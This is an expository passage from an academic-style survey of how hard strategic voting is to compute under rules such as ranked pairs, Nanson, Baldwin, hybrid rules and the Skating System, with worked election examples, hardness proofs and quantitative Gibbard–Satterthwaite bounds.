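Ranked pairs builds a complete ranking of the candidates from their pairwise contests. It goes through the contests from the largest victory to the smallest and ranks each winner above the loser, unless that contradicts the rankings already fixed. The candidate at the top of the complete ranking wins.

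Under this rule, a ballot can change the winner of the election without changing the winner of any pairwise contest. Suppose three voters cast a b c, three cast b c a and four cast c a b, and the eleventh voter's true ranking is a c b. If two victories are equally large, the one whose winner comes earlier in the alphabet is considered first.

| Eleventh ballot | a beats b | c beats a | b beats c | What the rule fixes | Winner |
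|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c b (truthful) | 8–3 | 7–4 | 6–5 | a over b, then c over a | c |
| a b c | 8–3 | 7–4 | 7–4 | a over b, then b over c | a |

If the voter moves b, her last choice, above c, b's victory over c becomes larger. The rule then fixes that victory before it considers c's victory over a, which therefore no longer counts.

Under ranked pairs, if any ballot elects the target, some ballot with the target on top does too, according to *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012). The difficulty is therefore in ordering the other candidates, as it is under second-order Copeland. In *Complexity of unweighted coalitional manipulation under some common voting rules*, Xia, Conitzer and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by translating 3-SAT into an election. They ask whether the target can win regardless of the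 order in which the rule considers equal victories.

Their election has a challenger for each clause of the formula. The challenger beats t by 20 votes, but each of the clause's three literals has a chain of victories from t to the challenger. Each chain has one weak link with a margin of 20, and all its other links have a margin of 30.

The manipulator ranks t first, which cuts the challenger's margin over t to 19. If she also strengthens the weak link of one of the clause's chains to 21, the rule fixes that whole chain before the challenger's victory over t. The chain places the challenger below t, so the rule discards that victory. If she strengthens none of the clause's chains, the rule can fix the challenger's victory first, and t loses.

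For the literal x1, the weak link is the contest between x1 and ¬x1, so if the voter ranks x1 higher, she completes a chain in every clause that contains x1. For the literal ¬x1, the weak link is a contest between two helper candidates. Once the rule fixes x1 above ¬x1, this link contradicts the ranking, so she can't count x1 as both true and false. She can defeat all the challengers only if some choice of truth values makes every clause true.

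The three-variable, four-clause formula from the proof for second-order Copeland becomes an election with 39 candidates. A formula with 60 variables and 80 clauses becomes one with 761 candidates.

### Nanson's and Baldwin's rules

Nanson's and Baldwin's rules both eliminate candidates by Borda score. Baldwin's rule repeatedly removes the candidate with the lowest score, recalculating the scores after each removal, until one is left. In each round, Nanson's rule removes every candidate with a below-average score. *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014) lists the University of Melbourne, the University of Adelaide and the State of Michigan among users of these rules. Unlike Borda, both rules always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, because such a candidate never scores below the average.

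In the four-candidate election from the start, the ballot b c d a elects b under Borda. Under Baldwin's rule no ballot elects b, because a always reaches the final, where b can at best tie with a, 2 votes to 2, and then loses the tie-break.

Manipulation is difficult because every elimination changes the remaining candidates' scores, and so affects who drops out next. The hardness proof controls these changes with pairs of ballots such as u v w z and z w u v. Together they give u 4 points, v 2, and w and z 3 each, so u is one point above the average and v one point below. If either u or v drops out, the remaining three candidates have equal scores. A candidate can therefore have a lead that disappears when a particular rival is eliminated.

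Davies and colleagues use such pairs to translate exact cover by 3-sets into an election. The four triples from the STV proof, {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6} and {2,5,6}, give 13 candidates and 3,840 voters besides the manipulator. Before the manipulator votes, the target, t, is in last place.

| Candidates | Points ahead of t | When the lead shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| One for each triple | 1 | when the manipulator ranks t above them |
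| One for each element | 13 | by 26 when a triple containing the element drops out |
| A blocker | 78 | by 13 when an element drops out |
| A front runner | 1,530 | to zero once all the others have gone |

The manipulator ranks t first, for 12 points, and {1,2,3} last, for 0. The candidate for {1,2,3} now has the lowest score and drops out. Elements 1, 2 and 3 then lose 26 points each, fall behind t and drop out next. Each of them had lowered the scores of the other triples that contain it, so {3,4,5} and {2,5,6} each gain 26 points, and her ballot can no longer eliminate them. She can therefore remove only triples that don't overlap. If she removes {4,5,6} next, all six elements are gone and the blocker has lost its lead, so her ballot can push it below t. If even one element remains, the blocker is at least 13 points ahead of t, which a single ballot can't make up, and t drops out first.

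The proof for Nanson's rule is similar. The candidates that represent triples start just far enough above the average that a ballot can push one below it only by ranking it in one of the last few places, and there are as many of these places as triples in an exact cover. An element drops out in the second round only if one of its triples dropped out in the first. If any element survives the second round, t falls below the average in the third.

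### How hard are these two rules in practice?

Davies and colleagues also tested five quick methods for manipulating the two rules. They looked for the smallest coalition that could elect a target candidate, so their results apply only indirectly to single voters. In one experiment, they generated 3,000 elections with five candidates and five voters outside the coalition, and discarded about a fifth of them because the target won without manipulation. For the rest, they found the smallest coalition by exhaustive search and counted how often each quick method matched it.

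The table shows how often two representative methods found the smallest coalition, both for random rankings and for the urn model, in which voters tend to copy one another. Reverse applies the sorting method for scoring rules to one coalition member after another. Average Fit plans all the members' ballots together and assigns points according to how many more each rival can receive without overtaking the coalition's candidate.

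| Rule | Reverse, random | Average Fit, random | Reverse, urn | Average Fit, urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 95.7% | 99.8% | 96.1% | 99.9% |
| Nanson | 74.6% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Baldwin | 74.4% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 77.3% |

The best result for Baldwin's rule, 83.4 per cent in the urn model, came from a method that ranks the target first and the others in the order they would drop out.

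In a second experiment, on elections too large for an exhaustive search, no method was best in every case. At the largest size, with random rankings, Reverse needed 12.1 manipulators on average under both rules, while the worst method needed 16.1 under Baldwin's rule and 17.9 under Nanson's. Under Borda, Reverse never uses more than one manipulator above the minimum, but under the other two rules the excess can grow without limit, even with seven candidates for Baldwin and four for Nanson.

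Davies and colleagues conclude that the two rules are harder to manipulate in practice than Borda. This is plausible for coalitions, although a method fails their test merely by finding a larger coalition than necessary. The experiments show little about a single voter. With five candidates she can try all 120 ballots, and Davies and colleagues did not test a careful search like the one that works well for STV.

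### A pairwise round before the election

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, proposed modifying existing voting rules to make them harder to manipulate. They add a pre-round in which the candidates meet in pairs and the loser of each contest drops out. The original rule then chooses among the remaining candidates, using the same ballots. How hard this makes manipulation depends on when the organisers draw the pairings.

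If voters know the pre-round schedule before they vote, manipulation becomes NP-complete for plurality, Borda and maximin, which are all easy to manipulate without a pre-round. For the formula with three variables and four clauses, the proof for plurality uses 98 other voters and 16 candidates, including the target, one candidate for each clause and one for each literal. Each literal meets its negation in the pre-round. The other voters are evenly split between the two, so the manipulator decides which one survives, and the survivor counts as true.

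After the pre-round, the target has 18 first places and each clause candidate has 16. For each clause, four more voters rank its three literals first and the clause candidate next. Their votes go to a literal if at least one of the three survives. If none survives, the clause candidate gets the four votes, rises to 20 and beats the target. The target therefore wins only if every clause has a true literal.

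If the organisers draw the schedule at random once all the ballots are in, the manipulator can only ask whether she can give the target at least a given probability of winning. This problem is #P-hard. #P problems involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, not just deciding whether one exists. Here, the manipulator has to count the schedules under which the target wins. With 21 candidates, there are about 13.7 billion possible schedules.

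This result offers less protection against manipulation than its place in the complexity hierarchy suggests. Computing the target's exact probability of winning is hard, but in the elections that the proof constructs, this probability is the same whatever ballot the manipulator casts, so she doesn't need to know it. She could also estimate it by sampling schedules at random and counting how often the target wins.

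**During the voting.** The organisers can also draw part of the schedule, ask all voters to compare certain pairs of candidates, then draw another part, and so on. The manipulator then needs a plan for how to answer after every possible draw. This problem is PSPACE-complete for plurality, Borda, maximin and STV. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. In the proof, chance and the manipulator take turns setting the variables of a formula, and she has to maximise the probability that the formula is true.

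A pre-round keeps the Condorcet property if the original rule has it. But Elkind and Lipmaa point out in *Hybrid Voting Protocols and Hardness of Manipulation* that it can break the Pareto property. Suppose four voters rank a b c d, three rank c a b d and two rank d c a b, and all nine put e and f at the bottom. In the pre-round, c beats a by 5 votes to 4, while b and d beat e and f. Plurality then elects b with 4 votes, against 3 for c and 2 for d, although every voter prefers a to b.

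### Joining two rules

Elkind and Lipmaa generalise the pre-round. In their hybrids, one rule eliminates some of the candidates and a second rule chooses among the rest, again with the same ballots. They proved that these combinations are NP-hard to manipulate:

- STV followed by plurality, Borda, maximin or the cup, or any of these four followed by STV
- Borda or maximin followed by plurality
- Borda or maximin followed by Borda.

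In the proof for Borda followed by plurality, some minor candidates tie in the first phase, and the manipulator's ballot decides which of them survive. If too many drop out, their supporters' votes pass to a rival, who overtakes by one vote the candidate she wants to elect. She therefore has to choose a limited number of survivors who together keep votes from every rival. This is the set cover problem, which also makes it hard to find the smallest lie under maximin.

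Starting with plurality doesn't make manipulation hard. The manipulator can try each candidate in first place and solve the second phase for each, as under plurality with runoff, so plurality followed by Borda or maximin is easy to manipulate.

A rule can also form a hybrid with itself. If plurality removes one candidate at a time and recounts after each removal, the result is STV. Elkind and Lipmaa conjectured that many other rules that are easy to manipulate also become hard when repeated this way. Repeating Borda gives Baldwin's rule, so Davies and colleagues confirmed one case of the conjecture when they later proved that Baldwin's rule is hard to manipulate.

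Another approach is to let two rules each pick a winner and hold a runoff between the two winners. *Combining Voting Rules Together* (2012) shows that when plurality is combined with the cup, Copeland, maximin or Bucklin, manipulation by a coalition whose votes carry different weights is NP-complete with only three candidates. Computing a manipulation is easy for such coalitions under plurality or the cup alone, so the runoff adds difficulty. But with three candidates, a single voter can still try all six possible ballots.

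### When counting the votes is hard

Some rules make it hard even to find out who has won. Three well-known examples are:

- Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking of all the candidates that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement for each pair that a ballot orders differently. The top candidate of that ranking wins.
- Dodgson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner.
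- Young's rule elects the candidate who becomes a Condorcet winner after the removal of the fewest voters.

*Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) summarises what is known about these three rules. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that finding the Dodgson or Kemeny winner is NP-hard. Later work placed finding the winner under all three rules in a class above NP. A polynomial-time algorithm could solve the problems in this class if it could send a list of NP questions to an oracle and get all the answers at once.

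Dickey and colleagues settled the question for Stable Voting, a recent rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit that is used for daily public polls on stablevoting.org. The rule is recursive. A candidate A has a claim to win if A would win after some other candidate B is removed. Among these candidates, the one with the largest margin over the removed candidate wins. Only candidates who pass a test based on cycles of majorities are eligible. Finding the winner is PSPACE-complete because the chain of removals can encode a logical formula in which two sides take turns choosing the truth values.

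The outcome is also hard to guess from the pairwise contests. For a simpler version of the rule without the eligibility test, Dickey and colleagues give an example with 15 candidates in which the winner beats only one other candidate and a candidate who beats ten loses.

Bartholdi and colleagues wanted rules that are "easy to use but hard to abuse", and rules whose winner is hard to compute aren't easy to use. Election officials need the winner every time, and so does any candidate or journalist who wants to check the result, while a manipulator needs it only when she tries out a ballot. The difficulty may be small in ordinary elections, since existing programs can find the Stable Voting winner for up to about 25 or 30 candidates. But if worst-case hardness doesn't stop the officials in such elections, there is no reason to assume that it will stop a manipulator.

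A tie-breaking method can have the same effect. The original version of ranked pairs treats all candidates alike and elects every candidate who wins under some ordering of equal victories. Brill and Fischer proved that deciding whether a given candidate is one of these winners is NP-complete. Using a fixed order for equal victories avoids the problem but favours some candidates.

### The rules compared

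The survey by Conitzer and Walsh adds two rules, both computationally easy for a single voter to manipulate. Narodytska and Walsh showed this in 2013 for Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Faliszewski and colleagues showed it in 2014 for fallback voting, which works like Bucklin but lets voters rank only the candidates they approve of. If no candidate reaches a majority under fallback voting, the one with the most approvals wins.

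Whether the Skating System, which judges use in the finals of ballroom dancing competitions, is hard to manipulate is still an open question. *Skating System Unveiled* (Horn, Nüsken and colleagues, 2025) turns the system's method for a single dance into a voting rule. The rule works like Bucklin, except that when couples tie for the highest count, it compares the sums of their places counted so far. The lowest sum wins, and if the sums are also tied, the count continues among the tied couples. In one of the paper's examples, a couple that five judges place 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6 comes last of six, while a couple with 2, 6, 2, 4 and 2 wins.

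Horn and colleagues proved that a single judge can quickly work out how to stop a couple from being the sole winner. Nobody knows whether working out how to make a chosen couple win is also easy in general. For coalitions with weighted votes, that problem is NP-complete with only four couples. In a real final, a single judge could check every possible ranking, because there are normally at most six couples and so at most 720 rankings.

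The table covers a single manipulator who knows all the other ballots, in elections where every vote counts equally and simple rules break ties.

| Rule | Electing a chosen candidate | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin | easy | Bartholdi and colleagues, 1989 |
| Veto | easy | follows from the 1989 theorem |
| Cup | easy | Conitzer and colleagues, 2007 |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | Zuckerman and colleagues, 2009 |
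| Bucklin | easy | Xia and colleagues, 2009 |
| Schulze | easy | Parkes and Xia, 2012; Gaspers and colleagues, 2013 |
| Black | easy | Narodytska and Walsh, 2013 |
| Fallback | easy | Faliszewski and colleagues, 2014 |
| Plurality, then Borda or maximin | easy | Elkind and Lipmaa |
| Second-order Copeland | NP-complete | Bartholdi and colleagues, 1989 |
| STV | NP-complete | Bartholdi and Orlin, 1991 |
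| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | Xia and colleagues, 2009 |
| Nanson, Baldwin | NP-complete | Davies and colleagues, 2014 |
| Borda or maximin, then plurality or Borda | NP-hard | Elkind and Lipmaa |
| Plurality, Borda or maximin after a pre-round | NP-complete, #P-hard or PSPACE-complete, depending on when the organisers draw the schedule | Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003 |
| Skating System | open; preventing a sole win is easy | Horn and colleagues, 2025 |
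| Stable Voting | finding the winner is already PSPACE-complete | Dickey and colleagues, 2026 |

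## Can a rule be hard to manipulate in most elections?

The proofs behind the "NP-complete" entries in the last table rely on specially built elections, such as the STV election with 1,160 voters made from four triples. They do not rule out an algorithm that is fast and correct in all the elections people actually hold. Worst-case hardness is therefore "a leaky barrier to manipulation at best" (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006, *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*).

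### What "usually hard" would mean

No rule can make every election hard to manipulate, because a manipulator could keep a small database of elections that she has solved in advance. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore ask whether a rule could make, say, 99 per cent of elections hard. This requires a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each set of ballots. A rule is called "usually hard" under a distribution if every fast algorithm fails on most of the elections drawn from it.

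One way to measure how often manipulation is hard is to count only elections in which the manipulators can change the winner. In all the others, the same candidate wins whatever ballots the manipulators cast, so trying any ballots is enough to find the winner. Such elections are very common when there are many voters, so counting them would make manipulation look easy to compute under almost every rule.

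### An algorithm that looks for two winners

Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm, Find-Two-Winners, works with any voting rule and for coalitions as well as single voters. For a single manipulator it goes as follows:

1. Try any ballot and see who wins. Call this candidate x.
2. For each other candidate y, try a ballot with y first and x last. If anyone other than x wins, stop and report both winners with their ballots.
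3. If x wins every time, report only x.

With *m* candidates, the algorithm computes the winner at most *m* times. In the four-candidate Borda election from the first section, it might start with the truthful ballot b a c d, which elects a. It then tries a ballot with b first and a last, such as b c d a, which elects b. The voter cannot elect c or d.

The algorithm is certain to find every candidate the manipulators can elect if the election meets two conditions:

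- Exactly two candidates can win, depending on how the manipulators vote.
- The election is weakly monotone. This means that if some ballots of theirs elect y, then x does not win when they all rank y first and x last.

To see why, suppose the first ballot elects x and the only other possible winner is y. When the algorithm ranks y first and x last, weak monotonicity rules out x, so y wins. If an earlier attempt has already changed the winner, the new winner must be y.

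These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the election that opened the section on STV, seven voters cast a b c, five cast b a c and five cast c b a. The manipulator can elect a only by ranking c first, so the election isn't weakly monotone. If the algorithm starts with a b c, b wins. It then tries a c b, which also elects b, and c a b, which elects a, so it still finds both possible winners.

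The impossibility result follows because Find-Two-Winners succeeds on every manipulable election that meets both conditions, provided the rule has a quick way to compute the winner. If 90 per cent of such a rule's manipulable elections meet the conditions, at least one fast algorithm fails on no more than 10 per cent of them.

### Do ordinary rules meet the conditions?

Conitzer and Sandholm argue that a reasonable rule should be weakly monotone in most elections, since otherwise ranking a candidate higher would no longer count as support. A rule could make manipulation hard by counting a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a difficult factoring problem, but they don't consider such a rule satisfactory.

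They expect two possible winners because the candidates' scores tend to spread out as the number of voters grows. The top two are unlikely to be close enough for a few manipulators to choose between them, and the top three are much less likely to be that close.

They tested this on elections in which each voter has a noisy impression of one correct ranking. A voter agrees with the correct ranking on each pair of candidates with probability 0.6, and the simulation starts again if the answers form a cycle. They collected 1,000 manipulable elections for each setting. With three candidates and one manipulator, the share that met both conditions approached 100 per cent for every common rule as the number of voters grew. With random votes, it approached 100 per cent or at least exceeded 70 per cent. With five candidates, only STV fell short, probably in part because their test for STV was very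 conservative.

This evidence is incomplete for a single voter. Her problem can be hard only when there are many candidates, and the experiments don't show how often exactly two of, say, fifty candidates can win. For STV, Walsh ran experiments with up to 128 candidates, and his search was fast in almost all of them.

Conitzer and Sandholm also looked for ways around their result. One is to banish every voter whose ballot could have changed the winner, so that the outcome no longer matters to her. This makes lying pointless under any rule, but they prove that it can require banishing more than half of the electorate. Another is to draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them, which is one of the lotteries from the first section. But a candidate who beats all the others one-on-one then wins with probability only 2/*m*, or 20 per cent with ten candidates.

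### Distributions meant to be hard

An algorithm that does well on one distribution may do badly on another. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to solve this problem with distributions that concentrate on difficult elections. They hoped that an algorithm that usually succeeds on one of these would also usually succeed on any reasonable distribution. They called them junta distributions, because a few powerful cases stand for all the rest, and required five properties:

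- **Hardness:** the problem is still NP-hard when restricted to the elections that can occur.
- **Balance:** "yes" and "no" each remain the right answer in at least a fixed share of cases, so an algorithm that always gives the same answer often fails.
- **Dichotomy:** each election is either impossible or has a probability above a certain minimum, so the hard ones can't have a negligible weight.
- **Symmetry:** the target's rivals are all equally likely to be in any given place on the other voters' ballots.
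- **Refinement:** the target loses if all the manipulators cast the same ballot.

They then studied coalitions with weighted votes under scoring rules such as Borda and veto, with a fixed number of candidates. This problem is NP-hard even with three candidates. In their distribution, each manipulator has a random weight between 0 and 1, and each rival has a random lead over the target. The lead is large enough that the target can't catch up if every manipulator ranks that rival second, but small enough that the target could catch up if they all ranked the rival last.

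Their algorithm applies the sorting method for scoring rules, with the manipulators filling in their ballots one at a time. This keeps the strongest rivals nearly level, so the algorithm can miss a solution only if those rivals' combined scores fall in a narrow band. As the coalition grows, the band stays the same width while the range of possible scores increases. With three candidates and *n* manipulators, the proof gives a failure probability of at most about 4/*n*, which is 0.4 per cent for a coalition of 1,000.

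The main objection is that nobody has proved that success on a junta distribution carries over to other distributions. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, showed that the first three properties are too weak on their own. For each input length, they pick one input whose answer is obviously yes and one whose answer is obviously no, give each almost half of the probability, and spread the remainder over all other inputs. This distribution has the three properties, and an algorithm can answer the two special inputs correctly, say yes to everything else, and almost never be wrong. By this standard, even the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, would count as easy.

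Erdélyi and colleagues stress that this doesn't refute the version with all five properties, which Procaccia and Rosenschein designed specifically for voting. Procaccia and Rosenschein presented their choice as open to dispute, and also checked their algorithm on uniformly random scores. It usually succeeds on these too if the coalition is either much smaller or clearly larger than the square root of the number of other voters, because a much smaller coalition can rarely change the result and a clearly larger one can usually elect whomever it likes.

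Xia and Conitzer found the same threshold in 2008 for a very large class of rules, according to Conitzer and Walsh. Under some assumptions about the votes, the chance that a coalition can manipulate tends to zero if its size is below the square root of the number of voters, and to one if it is above. A single voter is far below this threshold in any large election, so under these assumptions she can rarely manipulate.

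### How often can one voter gain by lying?

Under plurality with three voters, three candidates (a, b and c) and alphabetical tie-breaking, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. A voter can gain by lying exactly when all three voters have different favourites, so that a wins the tie, and a supporter of b or c ranks a last. This happens in 36 profiles, or one in six. If we draw a profile, one of its voters and a new ballot for her at random, the probability that the new ballot elects someone she prefers to the original winner is 2/81, or about 2.5 per cent.

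Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give a lower limit on such chances for whole families of rules. They assume impartial culture, meaning that voters draw their rankings independently and all rankings are equally likely. They also need a measure of how far a rule is from those that nobody can manipulate, since a rule that follows one voter in all but a few profiles may offer hardly any chance to gain by lying. This distance, ε, is the smallest share of profiles in which the winner must be changed to get a rule that nobody can manipulate. For the plurality rule above, the smallest number is 80 of the 216 profiles, so ε is about 0.37. Changing the winner only in the 56 profiles where c wins would leave two possible winners, but a supporter of c who ranks a last could still sometimes gain by voting for b.

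Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008) proved the first general result of this kind in *Elections can be manipulated often*. It covers elections with three candidates and neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike. If such a rule is at distance ε from a dictatorship, a random ballot by a random voter succeeds as a manipulation with probability at least C′ε²/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and C′ is a fixed constant. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) extended the result to rules that aren't neutral. The rule must also be far from any rule with only two possible winners, and the lower bound falls to Cε⁶/*n*, where C is an extremely small constant.

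The proof first shows that if lies rarely succeed, where voters rank c can have little effect on whether a or b wins. Second, it uses the rule to build a method that compares the candidates in pairs and rarely produces a cycle. Finally, it applies a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about such methods, to show that the method must be close to one that follows a single voter or always puts the same candidate at the top or the bottom. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

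With three candidates, these results don't address computational difficulty, because a voter has only six ballots to try. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covers neutral rules with four or more candidates. It treats profiles as points in a network, linking two if they differ in one ballot. Profiles with the same winner form a region, and the proof shows that three regions meet in many places. There, two voters can produce three different winners by changing only their own ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, applied to these two voters, then shows that one of them can gain by lying in some nearby profile.

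In this result, the voter lies by reordering four neighbouring candidates in her true ranking. With ten candidates, there are seven blocks of four neighbours and 24 orders for each, so she can check them all with at most 168 ballots.

In *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, Mossel and Rácz (2011) removed the condition that the rule treats candidates alike. Many rules violate this condition because of how they break ties. With four voters and four candidates, no rule that always picks a single winner can treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Some elections also include a candidate who can't win, such as the dead man who received 828 votes for the New York State Senate in 2010.

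The table gives the minimum probability that a random lie by a random voter succeeds. In the first two rows, the lie is a completely random ballot. In the others, it is a random reordering of four neighbouring candidates.

| Result | Candidates | Must the rule be neutral? | ε measures the distance from | Chance of success, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues, 2008 | 3 | yes | dictatorships | C′ε² / *n* |
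| Friedgut and colleagues, 2011 | 3 | no | dictatorships and rules with two possible winners | Cε⁶ / *n* |
| Isaksson and colleagues | 4 or more | yes | dictatorships | ε² / (10⁹ *n*⁴ *m*³⁴) |
| Mossel and Rácz | 3 or more | no | all rules that nobody can manipulate | ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ *n*⁶⁸ *m*¹⁶⁷) |

### What an inverse polynomial guarantees

All four limits are inverse polynomials, meaning 1 divided by an expression in which *n* and *m* appear only with fixed powers. If the number of voters doubles, the limit of Isaksson and colleagues falls by a factor of 16. An exponentially small chance could halve with every additional voter, but the theorems show that no sensible rule can make opportunities to lie vanish that quickly when votes are uniformly random.

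Some decline in the share of manipulable profiles is unavoidable as the number of voters, *n*, grows. Under plurality, a voter can gain only if the leading candidates are tied or almost tied, and Friedgut and colleagues note that the share of profiles in which any given voter can manipulate falls at least as fast as 1/√*n*.

The guaranteed lower limits are tiny. For 1,000 voters, ten candidates and a neutral rule with ε = 0.1, the limit of Isaksson and colleagues is 0.01 / (10⁹ × 10¹² × 10³⁴), or 10⁻⁵⁷. At a billion random attempts per second, the expected wait for a success would be about 3 × 10⁴⁰ years. The limit of Mossel and Rácz is 10⁻⁴²⁷ here. Real rules can be far easier to manipulate than these limits guarantee. For the three-voter plurality election, the theorem of Mossel and Rácz guarantees that a share of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ of the profiles is manipulable, but the true share is one in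 six. They point out that their limits aren't tight and that they aimed only for a polynomial.

The theorems guarantee successful simple lies only in a small share of all profiles, so they also don't show that most manipulable elections are easy to manipulate. A rule could satisfy them even if 99 per cent of its manipulable profiles were hard. *Election Manipulation*, a short survey by Mossel and Rácz from December 2012, concludes that manipulation is "easy on average" unless the rule is close to a trivial one. Its more cautious conclusion, that computational hardness can't hide manipulations completely, fits the theorem better. Find-Two-Winners does cover most manipulable elections, but only if the rule and the distribution meet its conditions.

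Friedgut and colleagues point out that a random voter may succeed with reasonable probability because a few voters can easily find a useful lie, while most have none or can't find it. Repeating the experiment with new profiles and voters will eventually produce a success, but a single voter in a given election can't do this.

### Votes that aren't uniformly random

The main objection to the quantitative theorems is that real electorates don't vote uniformly at random. Under this assumption, called impartial culture, a voter who ranks one left-wing party first is no more likely to rank another left-wing party second than a right-wing one. Every candidate is also equally popular on average, so large elections are unusually close. According to *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022), Pritchard and Slinko proved that the expected margin of victory under scoring rules grows only with the square root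 of the number of voters. If one candidate has a steady lead in popularity, the margin grows in proportion to the number of voters, and a single voter's chance of changing the result shrinks much faster.

No theorem can show that manipulation is often possible under every distribution of votes. Friedgut and colleagues point out that for any rule one can choose a distribution that contains only profiles in which nobody can gain by lying. A general result therefore needs a definition of which distributions are realistic, and Mossel and Rácz list the extension to non-uniform votes as an open problem.

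Many studies use a different assumption, impartial anonymous culture, under which every possible tally of how many voters cast each ranking is equally likely. They mostly measure how often a coalition can change the winner, not how long it takes to find the ballots that would do so.

Semi-random models come closer to real electorates. An adversary chooses part of the election, such as the voters' general leanings, and chance adds some noise. An algorithm that does well in such a model can't owe its success to a convenient distribution. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2022) applies this approach to finding the winner under rules for which that is hard. It identifies only one earlier complexity result of this kind in the study of voting, which concerned computing rankings rather than manipulation. Researchers are still proposing new ways to measure manipulability. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?*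 (2026), for example, expresses the value of a lie in votes.

### Candidates on a line

Single-peaked preferences are the best-studied example of structured votes. The candidates lie on a line, like the tax rates in the first section, so each ballot must rank a candidate from one of the two ends last. The same holds for second-to-last place among the remaining candidates, and so on. With *m* candidates, this leaves only 2^(*m* − 1) possible ballots. For 20 candidates, that is 524,288 ballots, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 without this restriction.

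Some rules that are NP-complete to manipulate in general become trivial to manipulate when the number of voters is odd and all ballots, including the manipulator's, must be single-peaked. If we order the voters by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other candidate in pairwise contests. Second-order Copeland, Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule all elect such a candidate, so only the manipulator's first place matters and she has at most *m* cases to try. She also can't gain by lying, because a false ballot either leaves the winner unchanged or moves it further from her favourite.

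This argument doesn't work for STV, because the candidate in the middle may have few first places and drop out early. Conitzer and Walsh report that single-peaked preferences often make manipulation easier to compute, but not always. The results show how a hardness proof can fail once votes have a simple structure, and the proofs for STV and second-order Copeland rely on ballots that can be arranged freely. Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that the question may seem odd for single-peaked preferences, since a good rule that nobody can manipulate already exists for them.

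## When is lying safe for a voter who knows only part of the votes?

A manipulator who has seen every other ballot runs no risk, because she can work out the result of any lie before she votes. With less information, a lie may elect someone she likes less than the candidate her truthful ballot would have elected. Rules that are hard to manipulate with full information are at least as hard with less. For rules that are easy to manipulate with full information, missing information can make a useful lie hard to recognise, or make every lie risky.

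### One ballot she has not seen

In the four-candidate Borda election, two voters cast a b c d and a c b d, and the manipulator's true ranking is b a c d. When the third voter cast d b a c, the manipulator could elect b with either b c d a or b d c a. Now suppose she knows only that the third voter ranks d above a, which leaves twelve of the 24 rankings. The table shows the winner and the points of a, b and c in each case. Candidate d never has more than 5 points, so it always loses.

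| Third ballot | b a c d (truthful) | b c d a | b d c a |
|---|---|---|---|
| d a b c | 10, 7, 4: a | 8, 7, 5: a | 8, 7, 4: a |
| d a c b | 10, 6, 5: a | 8, 6, 6: a | 8, 6, 5: a |
| d b a c | 9, 8, 4: a | 7, 8, 5: **b** | 7, 8, 4: **b** |
| d c a b | 9, 6, 6: a | 7, 6, 7: a | 7, 6, 6: a |
| d b c a | 8, 8, 5: a | 6, 8, 6: **b** | 6, 8, 5: **b** |
| d c b a | 8, 7, 6: a | 6, 7, 7: **b** | 6, 7, 6: **b** |
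| b d a c | 9, 9, 4: a | 7, 9, 5: **b** | 7, 9, 4: **b** |
| c d a b | 9, 6, 7: a | 7, 6, 8: *c* | 7, 6, 7: a |
| b d c a | 8, 9, 5: b | 6, 9, 6: b | 6, 9, 5: b |
| c d b a | 8, 7, 7: a | 6, 7, 8: *c* | 6, 7, 7: **b** |
| b c d a | 8, 9, 6: b | 6, 9, 7: b | 6, 9, 6: b |
| c b d a | 8, 8, 7: a | 6, 8, 8: **b** | 6, 8, 7: **b** |

Bold marks a better result for the manipulator than her truthful ballot gives, and italics mark a worse one. The ballot b c d a helps her in five cases but hurts her in two. For example, if the third voter ranks c d a b, c wins instead of a, and the manipulator prefers a. The ballot b d c a helps her in six cases and never hurts her.

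Both lies take two points from a. The first gives c an extra point, and c can win if the third voter ranks it first. The second gives the points to d, which can't win because the first two voters rank it last. The second lie, b d c a, is safe even if she knows nothing about the third ballot, since it helps her in ten of the 24 possible rankings and never hurts her.

### Information sets and domination

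Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, built a general theory from comparisons like these. The information set, E, contains every profile of the other voters that the manipulator considers possible. In the example it has twelve members. Write r(P, U) for the winner when the others cast the profile P and she casts the ballot U. Then U dominates V if

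- r(P, U) is at least as good for her as r(P, V) for every P in E, and
- r(P, U) is strictly better for her than r(P, V) for at least one P in E.

A dominating manipulation is an untruthful ballot that dominates the truthful one. Here the ballot b d c a is a dominating manipulation, but the ballot b c d a isn't.

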